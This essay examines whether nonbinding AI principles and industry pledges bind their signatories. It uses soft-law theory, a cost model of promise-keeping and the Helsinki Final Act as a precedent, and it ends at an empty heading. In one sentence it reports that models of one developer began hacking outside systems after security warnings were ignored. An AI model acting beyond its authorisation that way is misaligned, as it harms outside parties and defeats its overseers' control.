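# Whether nonbinding AI principles can hold governments and companies to account

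## What nonbinding AI principles are, and what would count as a real constraint

A nonbinding AI principle is a written norm or pledge about how to build or use artificial intelligence. Others expect its signatories to follow it, but it creates no legal duty by itself. Lawyers call such texts soft law, in contrast to the hard law of statutes, regulations and treaties. The law professor Gary Marchant, in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, defined them as instruments that "set substantive expectations that are not directly enforceable by government". Enforcement may still be indirect. No agency can fine a company merely for ignoring a principle, but an insurer, a customer or a court hearing some other claim may penalize the company for doing so.

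Governments and companies have endorsed hundreds of sets of nonbinding AI principles since about 2017. Scholars and campaigners disagree over whether the principles change what the signatories do, partly because they measure different things.

### The main kinds

Some principles come from governments acting together. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly high-income countries, issued its AI Principles in May 2019 as a recommendation to states. The G20 adopted its own principles a month later, drawing substantially on the OECD text, according to Johnson and Bowman's *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance of AI* (2021). The OECD Principles now have 47 adherents, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In November 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted a broader Recommendation on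 the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which includes a rule against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Both texts address governments first. Johnson and Bowman warn that states may have little incentive to comply with such norms because they opt in to them. Treaties would not fully solve this problem, since they bind only the states that join them and do not bind companies.

Companies also make pledges to governments. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release and take other safety and security measures. In May 2024 a larger and more international group agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more organisations had joined by February 2025. The central promise at Seoul was to publish a safety framework, a document in which a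 company explains how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them.

The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text on internal controls and outside auditing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that it was a voluntary statement of principles and that it "sets forth expectations" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). His description closely matches Marchant's definition. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no mechanism to enforce it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

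Finally, companies write principles for themselves. Google published its AI Principles in 2018, and Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. A company can rewrite these documents without anyone else's approval. Sometimes it makes a material change without mentioning it in its account of the revision, so outsiders keep quoting a promise that no longer exists.

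### The Arizona State survey, and what has come since

In the largest attempt to count these texts, Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, at Arizona State University, searched worldwide for soft law programmes on AI governance that had appeared by 31 December 2019. They found 634, as they reported in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. About 90 percent dated from 2017 to 2019. Governments were responsible for 36 percent, which surprised Marchant, since people usually associate soft law with companies and campaign groups.

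*Soft law 2.0*, a fuller account of the same survey, breaks the total down by type. More than half of the programmes (344) were recommendations or strategies, and another 158 were sets of principles. Only 12 were voluntary moratoriums or bans, the type most plainly meant to stop a signatory from doing something.

About 30 percent of the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism of enforcement or implementation. The researchers counted third-party verification, but also employee training, a dedicated budget or an internal "champion" for the issue, so the share in which an outsider could penalise a signatory in any way must have been smaller. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant wrote that about two-thirds of the programmes had no public mechanism for ensuring that they would deliver what they promised. He advocates soft law,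 so he had no reason to exaggerate this weakness.

These figures are out of date. The database includes the OECD Principles, but the UNESCO Recommendation and all three company pledges to governments came too late for it. Since then, most of the growth has been in documents other than general principles. An inventory of AI ethics guidelines kept by the research group AlgorithmWatch listed over 150 in June 2020, according to Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation*, and 173 by January 2024, according to Yilma's *From Principles to Process* (2025). That is slow growth after the burst of the late 2010s, although it may partly reflect how actively AlgorithmWatch updated the list. Technical standards are far more numerous. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a 2024 dataset of more than 1,400 AI standards from four standards bodies.

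Governments have also adopted binding law, but unevenly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most advanced models. It counts individual provisions, so its figures are not directly comparable with counts of whole programmes. As of July 2026, 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

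The mapping leaves out the United States, where the federal approach remains voluntary. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, invites companies to submit unreleased models for government assessment up to 30 days before giving trusted partners access, and it rules out mandatory licensing. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, calls the order "a textbook example of soft law".

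### Compliance and effect

Suppose a company already tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release because its large customers insist on it. If the company then signs a pledge to run those tests, it complies fully, but the pledge does not constrain it because it would have run the same tests without it.

A pledge can also have a large effect even when a company only partly complies. A second company that has never published a safety report might pledge to publish one for each of its next ten models, then publish six. An auditor would score its compliance at 60 percent, but if the pledge led to those six reports, it had far more effect than the first company's pledge. Auditors' scores for the 2023 and 2024 pledges measure compliance. Showing that the pledges had an effect also requires an argument about what the companies would have done without them.

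The 2026 accord is a real example of the first case. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six signatories had already adopted several of the practices it recommends. Signing changed nothing about those practices at the time, but it could matter later if a company wanted to drop one and found that its signature made this awkward. A promise acts as a constraint when keeping it becomes inconvenient, which is also when AI companies are hardest to hold to account. Marchant argues in his Carnegie Council article that guidelines work best where following them is profitable, for instance because it makes products interoperable, and that AI poses the harder problem of getting companies to follow guidelines that hurt their profits.

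Comparing signatories with non-signatories does not by itself isolate a pledge's effect, because the two groups may have differed before anyone signed, which is called a selection effect. Suppose companies that signed a testing pledge now test 90 percent of their models, while companies that did not sign test 50 percent. If the signatories were already testing 85 percent before they signed, and the others tested 50 percent throughout, the pledge can account for at most 5 points of the 40-point gap. Selection can also hide a pledge's benefits. Companies under heavy criticism may sign for protection, and signatories then look worse than non-signatories even if the pledge improved them. To isolate the effect, researchers need to know how both groups behaved beforehand and why some companies signed.

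Decoupling, where an organisation announces a policy without changing its practice, causes a different error. The organisation might publish principles and appoint an ethics committee that no product team ever consults. Anyone who counts policies and committees will then record progress that has not occurred. The Arizona State count could not have detected decoupling because it relied on what programmes publicly stated.

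Evidence of decoupling tends to come from inside the organization. On the day of the accord, the *New York Times* used company emails to report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) covered that report alongside the signing. One such report does not establish that a company's policies are for show, but the public could not have learned what the emails contained from OpenAI's published policies.

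### How a promise becomes a lever

A promise is a lever when outsiders invoke it and thereby change conduct that would otherwise have gone on. That takes four steps:

1. A breach becomes visible to someone outside the decision.
2. An advocate, who may be a journalist, an employee or a campaign group, invokes the promise against the signatory.
3. An enforcing third party acts. This is anyone able to impose a cost on the signatory: a regulator, court, legislature, customer, investor or workforce.
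4. The signatory changes its conduct.

The later sections use different kinds of evidence for different steps in this chain, and very few studies follow a promise through all four.

Publicity alone sometimes seems to move a case from the second step to the fourth. When others show that an organisation has broken its word, it may lose trust, staff or customers, a loss known as a hypocrisy cost. Usually, though, someone has to withdraw their trust, work or business, so the third step still happens, but less formally. Marchant's favourite example comes from stem cell research, where the leading journals publish only authors who show that they followed the field's agreed standards. The standards have no legal force, but editors control access to publication, which scientists badly want, and requiring authors to show compliance exposes breaches at submission. AI companies face no equivalent gatekeeper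 when they release a model.

Liu's comparison of two older American frameworks also points to the third step. In 2014 the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued a voluntary framework for managing cybersecurity risks. Three years later a presidential order and a budget-office memo gave federal agencies 90 days to report how they were applying it, and agencies that did badly risked cuts to their technology budgets. The framework then spread to government contractors, and several states gave companies that followed it a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

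The Obama administration's 2012 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights also began as voluntary, with a promise to seek legislation. The administration drafted a bill in 2015, but industry and consumer groups both attacked it, and no member of Congress sponsored it. Liu argues that the effort failed because the government had no power over Facebook or Google comparable to its control over its own agencies' budgets.

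The comparison makes it plausible that the third party's power matters more than the wording of the promise, but two cases chosen for contrast cannot prove a rule. The cybersecurity framework also remains voluntary for most private operators of critical infrastructure, and neither case depended on an advocate exposing a breach. If power does matter more, the institutions that Schwab and colleagues describe look weak, because governments set up almost all the AI evaluation bodies in their sample without power to act on what they find. These bodies can reveal a breach but must rely on others to respond to it.

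Consumer-protection law is one route to enforcement by a third party, and it recurs in several later cases. In the United States and many other countries, it forbids businesses to deceive their customers or treat them unfairly. A regulator can therefore sometimes act against a company that made false public statements about safety, even though the company's pledge created no duty by itself.

### A first foothold, or ethics washing

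Supporters of nonbinding principles see them as a step toward binding law. Yilma notes that civil society groups write principles largely as advocacy tools, meant to shape later policy, and that many authors regard theirs as building blocks for legislation. The EU, for example, published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI before it proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the Act took its definition of an AI system from the OECD. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen argue in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* that states can use soft law to test commitments before they formalise them, and point out that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding when it was adopted. Supporters add that the alternative to a weak rule is often no rule. Marchant recalls people insisting, some fifteen years before he wrote, that only hard law could govern nanotechnology, and in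 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it.

Critics say much of this is ethics washing, in which organisations publish principles to look responsible while holding off laws that would constrain them. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) reports that many organisations that proposed ethical guidance for AI also argued strongly for self-regulation, and in many cases used their internal guidance as an argument against hard law. According to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), technology leaders were still advocating self-regulation and co-regulation in 2019. If legislators accept the argument against hard law, nonbinding principles are worse than none, because they delay statutes that might otherwise have passed.

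Supporters and critics of soft law both accept that nonbinding principles can be empty without something to back them. *Soft law 2.0*, written by supporters, warns that programmes without incentives and mechanisms may come to look like "ethic-washing" props. It lists the wish to avoid inflexible regulation among the incentives that make soft law work, and gives the example of video game publishers, who created a rating system to keep government out of their industry. Critics would cite the same example to show companies using soft law to avoid regulation. Whether such an arrangement constrains companies depends on what they give up in return. The game publishers adopted a working system because they believed the threat of regulation. Where nobody expects legislation, a company can satisfy current political demands just by signing a set of principles.

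That makes the 2026 accord a difficult case for the foothold view. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. But the text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which Basu reads as keeping a tougher federal regime possible. An advocate could quote that phrase back at the signatories if they lobby against a bill. Whether the accord has hastened or delayed such a bill depends on what Congress would have done without it. Yilma faces the same problem with earlier texts, and finds it unclear how much principles written by civil society groups have shaped any AI legislation.

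## Theories of how a promise without penalties could bind

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and is not bound by it. Cheap talk is useful when both sides want the same outcome. For example, two drivers meeting on a narrow road both gain if one signals honestly which side she will take. It is much less useful when the two sides' interests conflict. A company that intends to skip its safety tests has as much reason to promise them as a company that intends to run them, so outsiders learn almost nothing from the promise.

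In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons distinguishes two burdens that can make a promise more than empty words. The first comes before signatories commit, as when a government uses up political support to get a treaty through a hostile legislature. Only governments that value the treaty will accept this burden, so it screens out the insincere, but it does not change what anyone wants to do. The second comes if a signatory breaks its word. This burden can constrain signatories because it makes breaking the promise less attractive. Most AI principles are easy to sign because no legislature has to approve them, and the texts contain no penalties. They can therefore bind only if someone imposes consequences on signatories that break them.

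### Why governments choose soft law

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) gives a standard account of how states choose between the two. It treats legalisation as a matter of degree: law is softer when it obliges its parties less, is less precise, or delegates less of its interpretation and enforcement to a third party. States accept softer law because hard agreements take longer to negotiate, reduce their control over their own policies, and fix the terms before anyone knows how they will work out. A government that does not yet know how to test an AI model well, for example, has a good-faith reason to prefer a principle it can revise.

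Vague wording makes soft law easy to sign but also easy to evade, because parties with different interests can agree on a text and later deny having broken it. *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations* (Qiu and Cheng, 2026) examined 47 AI governance documents, most of them soft law, and found that they converge on safety, fairness and a "human-centric" approach. Part of the agreement comes from nominalisation, or turning verbs into nouns. "The mitigation of risks", for example, leaves out who has to mitigate them. Qiu and Cheng argue that such wording produces consensus on the surface while making the texts harder to enforce. They infer this from the language of the documents, and did not compare what happened when someone tried to enforce a vague text and a precise one.

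### Holding a signatory to its own words

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described the basic mechanism, which they call accountability politics, in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), a study of campaign networks that cross national borders. Activists take a position that a powerful actor has publicly endorsed and use it to expose the gap between what that actor says and does. Keck and Sikkink knew that governments often endorse principles just to deflect attention. Activists can use even an insincere endorsement, because they only have to show that the government has not met the standard and no longer have to persuade it that the standard is right.

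Exposure achieves little if the government can ignore its critics. Keck and Sikkink's boomerang pattern describes a way around this. Local activists whose government blocks them take their information to organisations abroad, which rally foreign governments or international institutions to press the activists' government. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* describes this advocacy as running from local to international and back to local. In effect, the activists look abroad for a third party to enforce the promise because there is none at home. The Moscow Helsinki Group, which Soviet activists founded in 1976 to monitor their government's compliance with the Helsinki Final Act, became part of such a network, according to Snyder's *Symbolic Politics and the Cold War* (2009).

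Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Sikkink then built several throws of the boomerang into a longer sequence, the spiral model. A 1999 chapter by Risse and Sikkink, reprinted in Risse's *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations*, sets out five phases:

1. Repression. The state abuses its citizens, and a network abroad tries to gather enough information to put it on the international agenda.
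2. Denial. The government rejects the human rights norm itself, usually by appealing to national sovereignty.
3. Tactical concessions. Under continued pressure, the government releases some prisoners or tolerates some protest, in order to recover aid or escape isolation.
4. Prescriptive status. The government ratifies treaties, writes the norm into domestic law, gives citizens a way to complain, and talks about the norm in the same terms to every audience. Abuses may continue.
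5. Rule-consistent behaviour. Compliance becomes a habit that no longer depends on who is in charge.

Insincere promises matter most in the phase of tactical concessions. Leaders in this phase assume that their words and concessions will have little effect. But the concessions make it easier for domestic opponents to organise, and foreign attention may protect those opponents. The government's language also starts to limit how it can respond to criticism. Once it has stopped calling the norm foreign interference, it has to dispute particular allegations, and critics can check every justification it offers. Risse and Sikkink call this self-entrapment. They think leaders regularly underestimate it, partly because leaders judge by a past in which human rights networks were weaker.

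A democracy can also trap itself with its own rhetoric. Most observers thought the Reagan administration had adopted democracy promotion as a weapon against left-wing governments such as Nicaragua's and Cuba's. But the American public and political elites took the principle seriously, and Risse and Sikkink argue that the administration had to be at least minimally consistent. It ended up encouraging democracy in Chile and Uruguay, whose authoritarian governments Republicans had regarded as loyal allies.

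According to the chapter, the spiral can stop at several points. A government can arrest or kill the few leaders of a young movement, as China did at Tiananmen Square. It can return to repression when foreign pressure eases, as Kenya's did in the early 1990s. Attention may also fade after a country accepts the norm but before its police change their behavior, and the chapter gives Mexico, Brazil and Turkey as examples.

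It is hard to tell how much of this effect comes from words alone. Risse and Sikkink acknowledge that some form of material sanction usually reinforces shaming, so a government that changes course after a campaign may be responding to lost aid. They say it would count heavily against their model if improvements ended as soon as the material pressure did.

Scholars have since extended the framework to companies. *The Transatlantic Relationship and the future Global Governance* counts a firm as committed to human rights if it at least states that it intends to treat voluntary codes of conduct as obligatory. By analogy, the companies that joined the Seoul pledge on AI safety in 2024 have committed themselves and skipped the denial phase. But they lack the force that drives the later phases. No opposition movement can vote out an AI company's management, and although its employees and customers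 can leave, they rarely act together.

### Who enforces a promise at home

Simmons starts from a pessimistic view of foreign pressure. Governments rarely punish each other's human rights abuses, because punishment is a burden that each hopes another will take on. Retaliation in kind doesn't work either, because no government will respond to another's abuses by mistreating its own citizens. AI companies could retaliate in kind, but if one company drops an expensive safety test and a rival responds by dropping its own, the rival saves money and the public is worse off.

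So Simmons looks for enforcement inside the country that made the promise, and identifies three routes.

The agenda route works even on governments that already sympathise with a treaty's aims. A treaty negotiated abroad arrives at a time the government did not choose, and the government is expected to respond. Before a treaty on the death penalty existed, a government's silence on the issue could be read in many ways, but once there is a text to ratify, silence can look like opposition. Reform becomes a higher priority even though nobody's preferences have changed. Simmons expects the effect to be largest where the legislature normally controls the agenda, because treaty-making lets the executive add an item to it.

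Citizens can use the promise in court against a government that does not sympathise. Some countries' courts can apply a ratified treaty directly, while others need a domestic statute first. Victims will not sue if they don't know their rights, or if they expect to lose because judges are not independent enough to rule against the government. A lawsuit that fails can still publicise a cause.

The third route is mobilisation, which Simmons relies on most to explain how a commitment can bind governments that never meant to comply. People decide whether to organise based on how much they value a right and how likely they are to win it, and a public commitment can raise both. *Mobilizing Civil Rights* (2023) restates the argument, saying that people win better rights when they are willing and able to press for them, and that ratified treaties help with both.

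These three routes, and Simmons's finding that rights improve on average after ratification, concern ratified treaties, which are law. With nonbinding AI principles, the agenda effect should survive, since a company invited to sign a pledge has to answer. Mobilisation may survive in a weaker form. Litigation is mostly unavailable unless another law, such as a ban on deceiving consumers, applies to the promise indirectly.

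In *Why Comply?* (2005), Xinyuan Dai formalized the domestic politics of enforcement in a game-theoretic model, illustrated with European agreements on acid rain. An international agreement benefits some people within a country and hurts others. In the model, a government's decision to comply depends on each group's electoral leverage and how well informed the group is. An international body with no power to punish could therefore still affect compliance, for instance by telling those who benefit that their government is cheating.

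The same reasoning can work against compliance. *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance* (Dai, 2006) models competing groups and concludes that democratic institutions help compliance only under some conditions, because the people who lose from compliance vote too. A company's investors, customers and scarce technical staff are a rough equivalent of an electorate. Some of them will want the company to keep a costly safety promise, and others would profit if the company broke it.

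### Promising what one would do anyway

Even if all these mechanisms exist, they may change little when signatories choose promises that hardly inconvenience them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, made this objection to a group of scholars they called the managerial school. Those scholars had observed that states mostly comply with treaties although nobody punishes them for breaches. They concluded that breaches come mainly from ambiguous terms, lack of capacity and uncontrollable social or economic changes, and that the remedies are better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency.

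Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but dispute the reason. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that orchestras whose rehearsals she has cut make no more mistakes than others. She decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that those orchestras switched to easier music.

States can choose treaties that are easy to keep, so a treaty's depth matters. The paper measures depth by how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties create a larger temptation to cheat, and a cheater must lose at least as much from punishment as it gains from cheating. In the paper's model of two countries with tariffs of 100 percent, a treaty to cut them by 5 percent holds if each side would answer cheating with two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain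 a cut of more than about 37 percent.

Most of their historical examples are shallow agreements. SALT II, the American-Soviet arms treaty of 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Countries made most of the Montreal Protocol's cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals before they ratified it. Trade law became stricter, but its enforcement became stronger at the same time, because the World Trade Organization ended the losing party's power to veto a ruling.

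Downs and colleagues admit that their measure of depth is crude, because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. They also concede some apparent exceptions, such as the START treaty, which cut nuclear warheads by about 40 percent without strong enforcement. However, they question how much credit the treaty deserves, because the Soviet system it was meant to restrain was collapsing.

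Downs and colleagues leave more room for advocates than it may seem, because they do not insist on a world court or formal sanctions. They suspect that the most effective enforcement is decentralised. A regulator or a group of large customers would be enough, if it could hurt the signatory enough to matter. They disagree with the managerial school about transparency, which they think is useless unless someone reacts to what it reveals. Between the world wars, for instance, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations of a treaty limiting naval power, and domestic politics discouraged a response to the ones it knew about.

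If Downs and colleagues are right, an AI company that keeps every promise may have promised little. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a different failure, in which a promise demands a lot but is not carried out. Their *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) argues that organisations adopt policies, offices and procedures because society expects them to, whether or not these help with the work. Following the procedures would often get in the way, so organisations decouple them from daily practice. They also avoid close inspection, and insiders and outsiders trust that everyone is doing the job properly.

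Simmons cites work by Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui that applies the idea to governments. In "radical decoupling", states sign human rights treaties because they expect nobody to enforce them, and what they do afterwards has little to do with the principles they signed.

An AI company's new ethics board would fit both decoupling and the spiral model's tactical concessions, so an observer cannot tell from the board's existence which is happening. If the company has trapped itself, as in the spiral model, critics should be able to use the board over time to win further changes. Under decoupling, the gap between policy and practice should last for as long as the company can keep inspectors out.

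### A worked illustration

The disagreement is partly about quantities, and some invented figures make it easier to see which ones matter. Suppose a company has promised to have outsiders test each of its models before release. Keeping the promise costs c. If the company breaks it, the expected loss is

d × a × e × L

where d is the chance that someone outside detects the breach, a is the chance that advocates then invoke the promise, e is the chance that a third party then acts, and L is what the company loses if it does. A company that cares only about these costs keeps the promise when the expected loss is greater than c.

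Suppose c is $10 million, L is $200 million, and d and a are both 0.5. If e is 0.1, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $200 million = $5 million, which is less than c, so the company breaks its promise. If e rises to 0.4, the expected loss is $20 million and the company keeps its promise. The decision changes at e = 0.2, where the expected loss equals c.

Because the terms multiply, a low value for any one of them lowers the whole expected loss. Perfect detection would only double the first expected loss, to 10, which leaves the company indifferent. If no third party would ever act, detection and campaigning have no effect in this model.

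Changing c, the cost of the promised test, produces the result that Downs and colleagues described. If the test costs only 1, the company keeps its promise even when e is 0.1, and an auditor would record full compliance with a promise that required very little. If the test costs 40, the company will run it only if e is at least 0.8.

The example is too simple in at least two ways. First, the chances are not independent. Advocates who expect a regulator to act have more reason to bring a complaint, so raising e probably raises a too. Second, the company acts on its own estimate of e, which may be wrong. If it assumes e is 0.1 when it is actually 0.4, it breaks the promise and may then face the consequences, much like the governments that Risse and Sikkink describe. The promise does not prevent that first breach, though it may prevent the next one.

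The company's third option is to withdraw the promise openly and stop testing. Its loss from doing so, w, might include bad press, resignations and lost customers. The company now compares its losses under the three options and chooses the option with the smallest loss.

| Chance that a third party acts (e) | Cost of keeping the promise (c) | Expected loss from breaking it | Cost of withdrawing it (w) | Cheapest choice |
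|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 30 | Break |
| 0.4 | 10 | 20 | 30 | Keep |
| 0.4 | 10 | 20 | 3 | Withdraw |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 | 3 | Withdraw |

When w is 3, the promise does not bind even if the regulator is certain to act. Stronger enforcement raises the expected loss from a breach, but the company avoids that loss by withdrawing, and the testing stops whether it breaches or withdraws. The promise binds only if the expected loss from breaking it and the loss from withdrawing it each exceed the cost of keeping it.

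This is a serious problem for the documents that AI companies write for themselves and can change alone. If a company removes a promise and leaves the removal out of its own account of the changes, it can suffer even less than if it had withdrawn openly, because advocates may be slow to notice. A pledge made jointly with other companies or to a government is probably harder to leave because the other parties may object, but if the text has no procedure for leaving, they have no set point at which to do so.

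### What the evidence should show

If others can use a promise to put pressure on whoever made it, promises should work better under six conditions, each of which can be checked against what governments and companies have done.

1. The wording is precise. A promise that names who will do what, and by when, leaves less room to deny a breach. There is a complication, which is that signatories choose the wording, so they may be precise only about things they already intended to do.
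2. Outsiders can see a breach. Promises to publish something should therefore do better than promises about internal decisions, because anyone can check whether a report has appeared.
3. Organised advocates are ready to use the promise. They need information, staff and some hope of success, and they have to outweigh the groups that would gain from a breach.
4. An enforcing third party exists and is willing to act. This condition divides the theories most sharply. If publicity changes costly conduct just as often when no regulator, customer or employee is likely to respond, Downs and colleagues have overstated the need for enforcement.
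5. Withdrawal is costly. Where it is cheap, pressure should produce weaker promises more often than better conduct, and a study that counts only breaches will miss this.
6. The signatory cares about its reputation with people who care about the promise. Simmons warns that reputations are divided by subject: breaking a human rights treaty does not make a state look like a bad trading partner. A business that buys an AI coding tool may likewise not mind that its maker skipped a safety report, while a safety researcher deciding whether to work there might mind a great deal.

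## The Helsinki Final Act as a historical precedent

The best-known case of citizens using a nonbinding text against their own governments comes from the Cold War. On 1 August 1975, the leaders of 35 states, including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and almost every country in Europe, signed the Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE) in Helsinki. Communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed 14 years later, and historians still disagree about how much the Final Act contributed.

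### What the states signed, and why

*The Helsinki Final Act* (1975) begins with ten principles. The third makes Europe's frontiers inviolable, and the sixth forbids intervention in another state's internal affairs. The seventh commits the signatories to respect human rights and confirms the individual's right "to know and act upon his rights and duties in this field". The signatories are to apply all ten "equally and unreservedly". Longer chapters cover military confidence-building, trade, and humanitarian matters such as reuniting families and easing the flow of information.

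The signatories of the Helsinki Final Act made clear that it was not a treaty by declaring it ineligible for registration under the article of the UN Charter that covers treaties. But they promised to publish it in every participating state and to meet in Belgrade in 1977 to discuss how they had carried it out.

The Soviet Union had proposed the conference because it wanted the West to accept the borders and the division of Europe that followed the Second World War, and it agreed to the human rights clauses in exchange for that acceptance. Anatoly Adamishin, a Soviet diplomat who worked on the negotiations, recalls in *The Final Act* (2005) that advisers told the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that the West would never sign without something on human rights.

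Soviet leaders saw the danger in those clauses. The historian Wilfried Loth, writing in Peter and Wentker's *Die KSZE im Ost-West-Konflikt* (2012), describes a heated debate in the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, shortly before the signing. Several members, including the KGB chief Yuri Andropov, feared that signing would invite Western interference. Foreign minister Andrei Gromyko replied that the government would still decide what counted as interference: "We are the masters in our house." Loth relies on the memoirs of a Soviet ambassador, while Adamishin remembers the conservatives keeping quiet because Brezhnev favoured the conference, but neither account suggests that the leadership had overlooked the clauses. After the signing, according to Adamishin, officials informally concluded that they should quietly bury the unwelcome provisions, which were not legally binding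 anyway.

Many in the West expected them to succeed. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, said the Soviets could write the humanitarian provisions "in Swahili" for all the difference they would make, as Pap (2025) recounts in *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process*. A commentator at *Le Monde*, quoted by the historian Baudet, called the Final Act a "diplomatic gadget which no one will read".

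The Soviet government could ignore the human rights principle but could not easily renounce it, because all ten principles had equal standing. A government that disowned the human rights principle would have given others an excuse to disown the third principle, on the inviolability of frontiers. French diplomats had pressed for this equality during the negotiations, according to research that Pap reviews.

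Moscow kept attending the review meetings partly because it still wanted other things from the West, including a conference on disarmament in Europe. Adamishin says that he and his colleagues had already secured the borders and often asked themselves why they should continue with a process that now brought only problems.

### The monitors and their arrest

Communist governments published the text as promised. In 1976 the US Congress established the Helsinki Commission, with members from both Congress and the executive branch, to monitor how the signatories behaved. The commission's *Implementation of the Final Act* (1977) reported that immediate and widespread publication in the Soviet bloc had greatly impressed private citizens and raised expectations. The governments mostly disappointed those expectations, and their gestures of compliance were "dilatory and largely cosmetic".

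The physicist Yuri Orlov founded the Moscow Helsinki Group on 12 May 1976 in the dissident Andrei Sakharov's apartment. Its members documented Soviet violations of the Final Act and sent their findings to the other signatories. In November, KGB chairman Yuri Andropov reported to the party leadership that Orlov had urged an American diplomat to get governments to use the group's material at the upcoming Belgrade meeting. Similar groups had already formed in Ukraine and Lithuania, and others followed in Armenia and Georgia in 1977, according to the editor's notes to *Goals of Helsinki Groups* (2018), an English edition of Andropov's report.

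In Czechoslovakia, activists launched Charter 77, named for the year of the Belgrade meeting. Snyder describes it as a grassroots effort that drew attention to contradictions between Czechoslovak law, what the government had signed at Helsinki, and daily life. Its supporters also argued that peace between states would not last unless governments respected human rights at home. This argument gave Western governments that cared mainly about security a reason to listen.

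The KGB had decided how to respond before any of these groups existed. In December 1975 Andropov told the Politburo that the country held 860 political prisoners, and that the KGB had given 63,108 people "prophylactic treatment" between 1971 and 1974. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2016), a research institute in Washington, show that he concluded the authorities would have to keep jailing dissidents whatever foreigners thought. The police arrested Orlov in early 1977, and the next year a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. By the end of 1978 the authorities had broken up most of the Moscow group, and its few remaining members ended its work in 1982. The CIA concluded in 1985 that the Soviet government had "effectively repressed" open human rights activity.

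Repression also became better organised. Loth finds that the Final Act led Warsaw Pact governments to expand their security services considerably, partly as a precaution and partly in response to dissidents. So for its first ten years, the Final Act probably made life more dangerous for the people who relied on it most.

### Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna

After the arrests, people outside the Soviet Union continued the campaign. Arthur Goldberg, who led the American delegation at Belgrade, proposed a private American counterpart to the Moscow group and helped secure $400,000 from the Ford Foundation for what became Helsinki Watch. Snyder shows that Helsinki Watch relied on documents from monitors in the East and planned to release its reports when the second review meeting opened in Madrid. Robert Bernstein, its chair, said in 1979 that nothing had done more to draw the world's attention to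 Soviet abuses than the persecution of the monitors.

Private groups could not speak at the review meetings or file complaints there. They needed a government to raise their cases.

At Belgrade, from October 1977 to March 1978, the Americans began to raise individual cases in public, which Western governments had previously done mostly in confidence. Goldberg's approach produced publicity, but the delegations could not agree on any of the more than 100 proposals they brought. They did agree to meet again. West Germany's chancellor and France's president thought that public accusations made Moscow less cooperative without helping the dissidents.

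The Madrid meeting lasted from 1980 to 1983, during the war in Afghanistan and martial law in Poland. The Soviet government wanted Western consent to its disarmament conference, so in the summer of 1980 it offered concessions on family reunification, visas and working conditions for foreign journalists. East Germany objected because it had the most to fear from easier emigration. The meeting nearly ended without a substantive agreement. Adamishin says he prevented this by warning an aide to Andropov, by then the Soviet leader. The disarmament conference opened in Stockholm in January 1984. Madrid is the clearest example of the Soviet government making humanitarian concessions to get something else it wanted, although the concessions were modest.

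Much more changed during the third meeting, held in Vienna from November 1986 to January 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev now led the Soviet Union. His government stopped jamming foreign radio broadcasts in 1988, which Adamishin counts among the concessions that made Vienna a success. The historian Oliver Bange, whose work Pap summarises, argues that Gorbachev's government was trading human rights concessions for military security.

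### Thomas's case for a "Helsinki effect"

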